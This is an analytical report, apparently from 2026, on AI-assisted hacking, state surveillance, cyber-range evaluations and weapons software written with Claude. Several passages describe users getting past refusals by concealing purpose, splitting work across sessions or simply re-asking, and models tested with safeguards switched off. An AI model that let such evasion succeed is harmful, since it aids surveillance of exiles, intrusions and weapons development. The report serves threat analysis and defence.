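| Breaking in | AI prepared the attack and humans approved it | AI built the tools and ran parts of the intrusions under human direction |
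| Taking and sorting data | AI, after humans approved what to take | AI, partly through scheduled jobs that ran without a human |
| Maintaining the system | Humans built it, and AI kept the records | Humans refined the agents' instructions, and AI rebuilt detected malware |

The Russian-linked operators seem to have kept closer control than some criminals did. Anthropic places most of their work in the middle of its range of autonomy because a human made each targeting decision. It places several criminal groups and the French-speaking activist at the most autonomous end, with agents that sometimes worked for hours or days with minimal supervision. More autonomy didn't necessarily mean more damage, since humans directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. An intelligence service may have good reason to supervise its AI agents closely, because a careless step could expose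 an operation that took months to prepare.

### Surveillance of citizens and exiles

Between January and July 2026, Anthropic also disrupted surveillance operations by state-aligned organisations, their contractors and commercial spyware vendors. The operators wanted software, translations, summaries and lists of names, and much of this work involved no hacking. Such requests look like ordinary office tasks when their purpose is unknown.

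In Iran, two units that Anthropic associates with paramilitary and domestic security agencies used 16 Claude accounts. One unit belonged to an organisation with seven departments and offices across the provinces, which, according to Anthropic, claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. Security offices may exaggerate their output to impress superiors, and the figure doesn't show how many profiles involved Claude. Anthropic has better evidence of the unit's activity on its Claude accounts, which included analysing 155,216 tweets and naming 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

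The other unit, based in Qom, used Claude to build surveillance tools, including a browser extension that looked like a program for checking prayer times but collected the identities of social media users. Both units built software for a central system called "Arman", where a person's file included their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and a tab labelled "action". Claude refused explicit requests to profile people, but the safeguards let through many requests to build the software that profiled them.

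A single consultant used Claude to design a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. Malian law requires a court order for some of this data, and the consultant designed the platform to avoid that requirement. The platform can produce a dossier on any phone number using an AI model that runs on the service's own computers. Anthropic stopped the development work by banning the consultant, but it couldn't switch off the platform.

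Several operations served Chinese state bodies. One operator used Claude to do the work of a team of analysts, compiling dossiers on Catholic cardinals, the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong practitioners. The dossiers recorded scandals and other possible leverage. In another case, Claude refused a request from a police academy student, but the student later obtained a document naming ten private citizens for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. A local state security bureau asked for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

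These cases count as espionage because state agencies or people working for them secretly collected information, often on people in other countries. They also harm civil liberties, because many of the targets were worshippers, journalists, protesters or people with a grievance against officials. Anthropic reports that the US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures. People may also stop protesting or speaking to journalists if they think someone is keeping a file on them.

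The surveillance in these cases involves a hostile actor, although surveillance is usually discussed as a societal harm that doesn't require one. For many of the victims, that actor is their own government. A security agency that looks only for foreign attacks on its own country would overlook the phones in Mali, though it would notice the interest in Vancouver.

### What larger samples show

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations.

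Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About 67% used it to develop malware, but only 6.5% used it to spread from one system to others inside a victim's network (lateral movement). Both espionage campaigns used it for lateral movement, which was unusual even among accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, even though it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. The researchers attribute its higher score to how it linked those techniques together with an AI agent.

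The rise in risk is less clear than the percentages suggest. The authors acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it. They also chose the 832 accounts because enough detail was available on them, and better investigations would produce more detail on serious attackers. The score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed. The most common techniques changed little over the year. A modest shift towards work inside victims' networks is consistent with the rise in scores but much smaller.

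Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, is one of a series by the Google Threat Intelligence Group. According to CyberInsider, it draws on investigations of break-ins by Google's subsidiary Mandiant, tracking of known groups, and activity that Google's own defences detected. Mandiant's investigators work with organisations that have been attacked, so they can find evidence that an AI company would miss.

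Their main example was a criminal campaign. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that a suspected financially motivated attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of AI agents there. In under six hours, the attacker planned, built and ran an operation that stole thousands of login credentials. The agents fixed technical problems without an operator.

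ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports a state-linked case from the same research, in which a group connected to China, which Google calls UNC6508, attacked US medical facilities and ran a local AI model on cloud systems it had compromised. No AI company could monitor that model or ban the group's account. If careful spies increasingly work this way, AI companies' reports will mostly describe those who take fewer precautions. The Chinese and Russian-linked operators who used Claude gave an American company a detailed record of their work, which seems a strange risk for an intelligence service to take.

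Google has described attackers' use of AI in increasingly urgent terms. In February 2026 it wrote that attackers had achieved "productivity gains" with AI in late 2025. By May it was describing "industrial-scale" use, and in November it announced that agentic threat activity had crossed "a significant threshold". John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told reporters that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". That may well be true, but it is an assumption rather than a count, and "some capacity" could mean anything from translating an email to running a campaign.

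### Whether AI has closed the gap between states and lone attackers

Anthropic argues that states and smaller actors now have access to the same advanced capabilities and differ mainly in intent. Townsend (2026) makes a similar claim in the headline *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. If this is right, governments have to prepare for far more attackers who are as capable as an intelligence service.

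A French-speaking activist working alone targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and got inside at least 14. The activist also built a search engine containing tens of millions of rows of stolen data, so that anyone could look up people connected to a political movement. Anthropic says that such campaigns would have required many skilled operators only a year earlier.

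Anthropic has no comparison group to support that judgement, but earlier attacks provide a rough baseline. In 2015 a hacker known as Phineas Fisher, who claimed to work alone, broke into the Italian spyware company Hacking Team and published about 400 gigabytes of its files. A lone attacker could therefore do serious damage before modern AI, but few people had the skill. AI has probably done more to increase the number of people who can do this than to raise the limit on what one person can achieve.

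The Russian-linked group's baseline is much higher. The US government blames the SVR for the SolarWinds operation of 2020, in which hackers got into American government departments through a software supplier. The SVR could already spy on ministries without a chatbot, so it would probably have attacked many of the same Ukrainian targets without Claude, though perhaps fewer at once and with more staff. GTG-1002 is harder to judge because less is known about its earlier work, but a state can usually hire people to do what the group's AI agents did.

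AI narrows the gap between state units and lone attackers only if it helps the weaker attackers more. If AI lets every hacker do five times as much, a state unit with 100 operators does the work of 500 people and a lone attacker does the work of five, so the ratio between them stays at 100 to 1. AI could plausibly help weaker attackers more with technical skill, since a beginner has more to gain from expert advice than an expert does.

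Guru and colleagues found some support for this. An account's technical sophistication was only weakly related to the rest of its risk score, with a correlation of 0.28, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation. But the sample includes only Claude users whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail. The most skilled attackers may be missing because they hid better or didn't need the help, which could make skill look less important than it is.

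States also have advantages that a model can't provide. In one of Anthropic's surveillance cases, an operator who knew no Arabic used Claude instead of a linguist to write to people in Syria in the local dialect and recruit them to report on Uyghur fighters. But the operator also looked for targets with relatives in Xinjiang, and only someone working with China's domestic security services could use those relatives as leverage. Similarly, a lone attacker couldn't have connected the Malian platform to three national phone networks.

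The activist's results are also hard to compare with GTG-1002's, because a small political organisation is usually easier to break into than a large technology company. The activist got inside a third of 42 targets, while GTG-1002 got inside a handful of 30. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Anthropic's: AI has reduced states' advantage in programming and routine technical labour, but states keep their advantages in money, legal power and access to people.

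Companies have reasons to prefer the broader claim. Anthropic ended its account of the Chinese campaign by arguing that the abilities attackers exploited also make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". When Google published its November findings, its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) invited readers to learn about autonomous attacks and the Google product that defends against them. The web page for Google's September report has a link for requesting a demonstration of its threat intelligence service. Frightening findings are good advertising for both companies and strengthen the case for regulation that LeCun objected to.

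However, Anthropic also admits to failures of its own. In one of the Chinese surveillance cases, Claude complied over many sessions without any safeguard intervening, and in another the user got past a refusal by asking again. A company that was only advertising would probably have left this out. Commercial interest is a better reason to doubt the companies' broad conclusions than their accounts of individual cases, because they can describe each attack accurately and still exaggerate how much AI changed it.

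## How much AI helps people hack: a controlled trial and network tests

Experiments can compare hacking with and without AI, which companies' reports of real hacking campaigns do not. RAND's randomised trial found that 2025 chatbots made little clear difference to how well people hacked. Tests of newer models within the following year were much more worrying, partly because those models could do the hacking themselves.

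### RAND's randomised trial

The British government wanted to know about attackers who aren't experts, so Aguirre and colleagues studied 157 people in skill tiers ranging from novices to technical participants, some with a background in cybersecurity. Half of them used AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Participants also attempted three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete operation. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

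Most of these differences were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising for a trial of this size. The 95% margin of error on a difference between two groups is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n₁ + p(1 − p)/n₂)

Here p is the success rate, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. With about 78 people in each group and a success rate near 50%, the margin is about 16 percentage points. If AI raised success from 50% to 60%, a trial this size would fail to detect the effect about three times in four.

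Splitting the participants by skill widens the margin of error. If half of them were novices, each group would have about 39 novices and the margin would be 22 points. The novices' 18-point gain could then reflect anything from a slight loss to a gain of 40 points. The 13-point gap between the gains of novices and technical participants is even less certain, with a margin of about 31 points. Aguirre and colleagues therefore describe the evidence that novices gain more as limited. To detect an 18-point effect reliably, they would have needed about 120 novices in each group, more people in total than took part in the trial.

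Almost everyone failed the harder chains, so the trial can't distinguish an AI that doesn't help from one that helps, but not enough for people to finish. Even if none of 78 people had succeeded, the true success rate could still have been nearly 4%, or a few hundred of every 10,000 would-be hackers.

AI seems to have helped novices mostly at the start, since their gains were largest on the first questions in each chain. The researchers attribute this to a mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. As in the five-step plot, early help achieves little if people still fail at a later step.

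Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either. AI may have changed who finished as well as how fast they worked, so random assignment protects this comparison from bias less well than it protects the completion rates.

Safeguards slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer them, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. A criminal could avoid these refusals by using an open-weight model, though it would probably be less capable.

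Other evidence differs on who gains most. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, describes a three-day contest on Hack The Box, a hacking practice platform. Teams with AI agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as human-only teams overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams, but less-skilled teams did worse with AI. The analysis covers 120 AI teams and 958 human-only teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. The sample is much larger than RAND's, but teams registered as either AI or human-only, so the elite teams with AI may have been stronger to begin with.

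Both patterns could be real, because a beginner can learn from a chatbot, while an agent may be most useful to someone who can direct it and notice its mistakes. If so, agents would widen the gap between intelligence services and amateurs, at least until the agents needed little direction.

### The same challenges with newer models

The participants had to read a chatbot's advice, follow it and work out what had gone wrong. By April 2026, AI agents could do all of this themselves. Sperisen and colleagues gave RAND's challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, in plain requests that showed no meaningful knowledge of hacking. A human intervened only when a process got stuck. The agents solved every challenge for less than $20 in total, including some that technical participants had failed to solve with a chatbot and eight hours.

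One model also used progress that another model had already made against a target, which saved time and money. An organisation that only partly cleans up after one intruder may therefore make the next attack cheaper, and may find it harder to work out who did what.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. The retest supports this, but researchers, not novices, ran the agents, so nobody measured how many novices would install the software, keep going and choose a worthwhile target. These obstacles seem much smaller than the ones in the original trial, though, and a chatbot can help with installation.

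The main reason not to apply the trial's result to current models is that the models tested are old. Sonnet 3.7 came out in February 2025, and even GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 came out in August of that year. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have grown about tenfold between August 2025 and December 2026. AISI has since reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the trend. The estimate is uncertain because only six of the test's tasks take a human expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them, so the test can no longer measure how much more they can do.

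### AISI's simulated networks

A cyber range is harder than a set of separate challenges because the model has to link many steps across several computers. AISI's first main range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the first range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack machinery. By May, a newer version of the model had completed both ranges.

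AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a firm that produces sensitive commercial research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no weak path built in for models to find, because AISI wanted to see whether they could discover a way in by themselves, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Two OpenAI models found one the first time AISI used the range.

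| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
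| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The spring figures are imprecise. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, so the rise from three to six could be chance. The December result, twelve successes in twelve attempts, is much clearer and implies a true rate of at least 74% under the conditions of the test.

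Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage to compromise the network, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

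Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) makes clear.
- No security team was watching the network or responding to intrusions.
- A setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, though no login credentials.
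- The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users.

The last three come from KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, which also quotes AISI calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The NCSC warned against reading the findings as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet the NCSC's basic standards.

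Zero Energy had no defenders looking for GPT-6 Astra, and that may matter most. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI testing company Irregular, reports that the model's average success rate on simulated network attacks was 100%, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that require evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. The newer model had improved considerably at finding and exploiting flaws but hardly at all at staying hidden.

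Irregular also found that its successes didn't extend to fully hardened targets. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cyber capability, which AISI says its results support. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy seems closer to the second criterion. The disagreement is probably largely about what "hardened" means, since a network can follow many good practices and still be much easier to attack than a well-run bank.

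### Weak attackers and strong ones

RAND's trial measured people using AI, whereas the range tests measured AI working almost alone. The trial is more relevant to weak attackers, who face the same difficulties as the participants: refusals from the AI, instructions they don't understand and the temptation to give up.

The range results are more relevant to strong attackers. An intelligence service might get a model without safeguards by stealing one or using one developed in its own country. It could also gain the initial access that AISI gave the models. But the tests don't measure uplift for such a service, because they don't include expert hackers attacking the same network without AI. A good team might also have broken into Zero Energy.

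This division is becoming less useful as agents improve. A novice who only has to give an agent a goal can achieve roughly what the agent achieves alone, and RAND's retest suggests that this is already true for simple targets. Zero Energy would also be within a novice's reach, if the novice had a foothold inside the network and could get a sufficiently capable model without safeguards.

Safeguards therefore make a large difference to weak attackers. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would still have a 59% chance of at least one success against Astra. Real attackers have a lower chance of success, because a long operation needs many answers and OpenAI can restrict or ban an account that keeps asking.

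Such safeguards offer little protection once an equally capable open-weight model exists. Open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, according to AISI reporting that KBY Technologies cites, and the NCSC therefore expects them to gain comparable hacking ability in 2027. If a criminal group then tried 1,000 company networks at $168 each and got into 1% of them, it would spend $168,000 for ten victims, or $16,800 per victim, which a single ransom could easily cover. The real cost could be quite different, but it would probably not stop the group.

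### Senator Warner's account of classified systems

On 11 June 2026 Mark Warner, vice-chair of the US Senate Intelligence Committee, made a much stronger claim about Anthropic's Mythos model. He said General Joshua Rudd had told him that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. Rudd leads both the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, and the military's Cyber Command.

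The Economist reported the remark second-hand on 14 June, after Rudd briefed Warner and Warner repeated it, according to Tom's Hardware. Tom's Hardware takes "our" in the remark to mean the NSA's systems, while Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* also includes those that Cyber Command manages. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* notes that no government agency has publicly confirmed the claim or disclosed which systems were involved.

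The break-in, if there was one, took place in a controlled exercise by Anthropic and the agency. The most specific public doubt comes from an unidentified US official, who told the Associated Press that Mythos had merely found vulnerabilities within hours, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*. That would still be serious, but it is not the same as breaking in, because a flaw may be impossible to reach from outside, or other defences may stop an intruder from using it. Agencies also normally keep classified networks off the public internet, so the testers presumably gave Mythos access that a foreign attacker would first have to obtain.

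AISI's tests make part of the claim plausible. Mythos Preview took over a small, weakly defended network in some attempts, and government systems can be old and poorly maintained. The tests don't support "almost all", and the claim is hard to assess without knowing how many systems the exercise covered, whether anyone was defending them and what access the model had.

Warner also argued for a policy, warning against relying on voluntary testing by a "less ethical CEO" and expressing relief that the developer was Anthropic, according to a fuller quotation on the website Virtual Uncle. Some people online had wrongly circulated the remark as confirmation by the NSA. The Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Mythos 5 the next day, which encouraged further speculation, but Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) links that order to a reported way around the model's safeguards, not to the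 exercise.

Warner's account is therefore reasonable evidence that a test alarmed a senior general, but weak evidence of how far the model got. Rudd could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the conditions of the exercise, without naming any systems.

### Whether established defences are enough

Many security professionals think familiar defences can contain the threat. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne complains in CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) that people are using cybersecurity as "an excuse for these AI doomer arguments" when they should be hardening their systems. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cyber agency CISA, recommends that AI companies monitor their agents, limit their permissions and look for unusual behaviour, though he accepts that this will reduce capability and speed somewhat.

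Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, objects to a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Martin calls it "not a credible warning" because Amodei doesn't explain how the swarm would survive or escape law enforcement.

Part of this argument applies only to AI that acts without orders, not to hostile actors. Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, points out that Anthropic's most capable models need what are effectively supercomputers to run, so they couldn't copy themselves across the internet. Criminals don't need a model to escape, because attackers already use cheap open-weight models or buy access from illegal resellers, according to the NCSC.

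The best evidence for the optimists comes from real attacks. In late November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). But the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the agency thought good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future tools may make attacks harder to spot.

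The NCSC still believes that the tools provide uplift, since they work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run.

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, replies that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his argument that an AI system gets a clear signal when attacking, because an attack either works or doesn't, but often gets no such signal when defending. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. A human therefore has to approve each risky change, which removes much of the speed that AI offers.

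This seems to conflict with the NCSC's view that defenders have a structural advantage, but both could be true if the advantage takes years to use. Chismon says autonomous defence isn't ready to rely on, and advises organisations to keep improving their security in the traditional way while researchers work on it.

Speed decides much of the contest over known flaws:

time exposed = time to install the patch − time attackers need to exploit the flaw

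An organisation that installs patches after seven days is safe from a flaw if attackers need ten days to develop an attack. If AI reduces the ten days to one, the organisation is exposed for six days without having changed its practices. This is why the NCSC now wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours. It also wants them to take systems offline if they can't patch or monitor them.

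The two sides recommend much the same measures and differ mainly over how many organisations will adopt them in time. A bank can probably patch within hours, but a small hospital may have nobody on duty to do it. Staffing is also a problem for governments. Senator Mark Warner's office says in *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026) that the Trump administration has removed nearly a third of CISA's workforce since January 2025, mostly senior career officials.

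## Missile, drone and targeting software written with AI in Yemen, Russia and China

Modern weapons depend on software, so a model that writes good code can help build them. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes six cases in which people used Claude for work on conventional weapons (those that aren't nuclear, chemical or biological). Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four cases the users worked on the weapons themselves, and in the other two they bought goods or gathered intelligence.

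Governments and UN investigators usually reconstruct such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, but an AI company can see some of the design work as it happens. Anthropic's account is the main public evidence for all six cases, and the news reports about them rely on it. The people in the four weapons cases already had relevant expertise and hardware, so these cases are weak evidence of whether AI could turn a beginner into a weapons engineer.

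### Guided rockets and missiles in northern Yemen

A cell in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres at more than five times the speed of sound. Anthropic doesn't name the group behind the cell, but Associated Press' *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) notes that the Iran-backed Houthis control the area. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* and CNN also link the cell to the Houthis.

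The cell already had rocket hardware and some engineering knowledge. It used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to write and tune the software that steers and stabilises a vehicle in flight, and to run flight simulations. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests, but the cell got others through by hiding what the software was for and splitting the work across many sessions.

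The cell got furthest with the guided rocket, firing one in a field test. The test appears to have failed, since within hours the cell's members were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic doesn't say whether the software or the hardware caused the failure, and it has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. It reports no tests of the two larger missile projects, and the 2,000 km range is only a goal.

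If the cell does belong to the Houthis, it could already draw on fairly advanced missile technology. The Houthis have fired ballistic missiles at Israel, nearly 2,000 km away, since 2023, and UN investigators and Western governments have traced many of their weapons to Iranian designs and parts. Claude may therefore have done more to reduce their dependence on Iranian engineers than to help them get long-range missiles. Anthropic saw only part of the programme, so it can't say how much of the work the cell could have done without AI.

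### A drone swarm designed by Russian freelancers

In a project called "DronDoc" or "Serafim", a small Russian team set out to build a swarm of kamikaze drones that would find and attack targets without an operator. Anthropic thinks the members were freelancers with ties to a regional university rather than state employees. They used eight of their nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. They claimed funding from the Ministry of Defence and two other Russian programmes. Anthropic couldn't verify this, and freelancers looking for customers have a reason to exaggerate their connections.

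The team had real circuit boards, rented computing power and combat footage from Ukraine collected online. Claude wrote and tested the core software, including the parts that coordinated the drones and guided them to their targets. The design let an onboard AI model choose targets, including people, and order a detonation with no human involved. The team trained another program to label what appeared on camera as "enemy" or "friendly". Its demonstration target was in Ukraine's Donetsk region.

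The project began in mid-May 2026 and Anthropic's report covers the period to August, so the team had at most three and a half months to load code onto real boards and connect them to a simulation, both of which it did. Anthropic doesn't report any flights, and it is unclear whether the Russian army wanted the system.

Partial autonomy is already common in this war. On current Ukrainian drones, an operator selects the target and software flies the last few hundred metres. The Russian team wanted to remove the operator too, a much larger step because the software would then have to tell a soldier from a civilian. Such a drone could still be dangerous if its software were poor, since it could kill the wrong person.

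### Air-defence software and 12 targets in Taiwan

A researcher in China used Claude to build software for planning attacks on an opponent's air defences, including radar jamming. It had about 16 modules and went through 12 versions. The software ranked radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability, estimated how well jamming would work against them, and assigned missions over a campaign of several days.

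Midway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early-warning radar, Patriot missile batteries and major air bases. These targets leave little doubt that the software had a military purpose, which is often hard to establish with dual-use code.

Anthropic links the researcher to Chinese research institutions, including the Academy of Military Sciences of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The researcher evidently knew the subject and had a second AI model running on an internal network. Claude wrote most of the code, from the physics of radar detection to the user interface, and drafted targeting instructions in Chinese.

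Nobody has shown that the PLA adopted the software or that its results were accurate. Accuracy would depend on data about how Taiwan's radars and missiles perform, much of which is presumably secret. With poor data, the program would produce a precise-looking plan that might fail. Taiwan is the obvious scenario for a Chinese specialist in this field, and the PLA had surely planned for it before. As in the state espionage campaigns, Claude probably saved labour that the state could have paid for anyway.

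### Proposals, purchasing and research

In the remaining three cases, Claude did mostly office work. One user in China worked on a system for intercepting torpedoes. Anthropic thinks the user was associated with a Chinese manufacturer that hoped to sell the system to the navy. Claude helped with parts of the control software, but mainly it wrote a proposal of more than 200 pages. The user had Claude criticise each draft in the role of a hostile expert. Anthropic doesn't report whether the navy accepted the proposal.

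A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for Chinese and Hong Kong intermediaries who could supply European goods. Claude drafted requests for quotations that concealed the final customer. The manager wanted German magnetic sensors and oxygen systems for aircrew, among other things, and told a director in writing that the aim was to get around European trade controls. The manager already had customers, and Claude did much of a procurement clerk's work. Most of the requests looked ordinary on their own, which made the scheme hard to detect. It is unclear how many of the goods arrived.

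The last user led a three-person team in China that wrote intelligence briefings for senior officials. The team used Claude to search public sources for information on foreign microwave weapons, including one designed to stop drone swarms, and to work out who supplied a key component. Claude also compiled a 23-page report for the leadership. Anthropic was impressed by the team's methods but doesn't say whether the team identified the right supplier.

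### When software is the bottleneck

AI that writes code speeds up a weapons programme only if the programme is waiting for code. If a group works on software and hardware at the same time, then roughly:

time to a first working weapon = the longer of software time and hardware time

Suppose a group develops a weapon's software and hardware at the same time, and the software would take 18 months and the hardware 6. If AI cuts the software to 3 months, the group has a weapon after 6 months instead of 18. But if the hardware takes 24 months, AI doesn't bring the date forward.

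Small drones are closer to the first case, because many of their parts are cheap consumer goods and the hard part is making them fly and aim by themselves. A long-range missile is closer to the second, because it needs powerful motors, heat-resistant materials and precise machining, none of which a chatbot can supply. The Chinese targeting suite needed good data but no factory.

The formula is too simple because each side of the work depends on the other. Every failed test uses up a rocket, so better simulations or faster diagnosis of failures could reduce the number of rockets a group has to build. Bad code written by AI would increase it.

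Arms embargoes work mainly on hardware, because a navy can seize a shipment of missile parts but not code. They will probably remain useful when manufacturing is what limits a weapons program, and become less effective when the limit is software. The Moscow purchasing case suggests that even a country with a large arms industry wants foreign parts.

### Tests of targeting and drone software

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, argues in Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that models have become much better at this work and would have been worse a year earlier at improving the software on a drone or missile. Anthropic also published test results in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) on the day it released the six cases.

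The first group of tests was about finding people. In one, models had to use invented posts about protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata to work out which social media accounts belonged to the same person. A typical sample contained 37,000 words, which would take an analyst about two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview produced a complete assessment in about 11 minutes.

In two further tests, models had to work out where 6,000 photographs were taken and, from a week of posts, where 1,697 Twitter users lived. In the drone tests, models wrote flight software for a simulated drone, then revised the code based on how the drone flew. In the main drone test, the drone had to hit a vehicle using only a camera and basic sensors.

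| Model | Photographs: median error | Twitter users' homes: median error | Hits on a parked, brightly coloured vehicle | Hits on the same vehicle when moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 20 km | 70% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 21 km | 53% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 22 km | 80% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 26 km | 15% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 31 km | 5% | 0% |

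The photograph results are impressive. The best players of GeoGuessr, a game about recognising places, have a median error of 151 km, but they played with different images, so the comparison is rough.

At least one model placed 135 of the Twitter users within a kilometre of home, but 95 of these had given their location away by naming a street, a venue or a student hall, and Anthropic thinks another 23 were mostly lucky guesses. A patient person could have found many of them. Anthropic argues that the cost of an analyst's time, rather than secrecy, protects most people from this kind of search. If so, cheap AI removes much of that protection even when it is no better than the analyst.

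The drone software was unreliable outside easy conditions. No model's software consistently hit vehicles that were camouflaged, evading or surrounded by decoys, and Opus 5's hit on only 20% of launches across all nine settings. In a second test, most models could drop a payload within five metres of a stationary target. When the target was weaving and the wind was gusty, Opus 5 did so on 28% of flights, and no other model exceeded 7%. In a third test, Opus 5 reached its destination on about a third of flights when satellite navigation cut out, but every model failed in the hardest setting, which involved false navigation signals.

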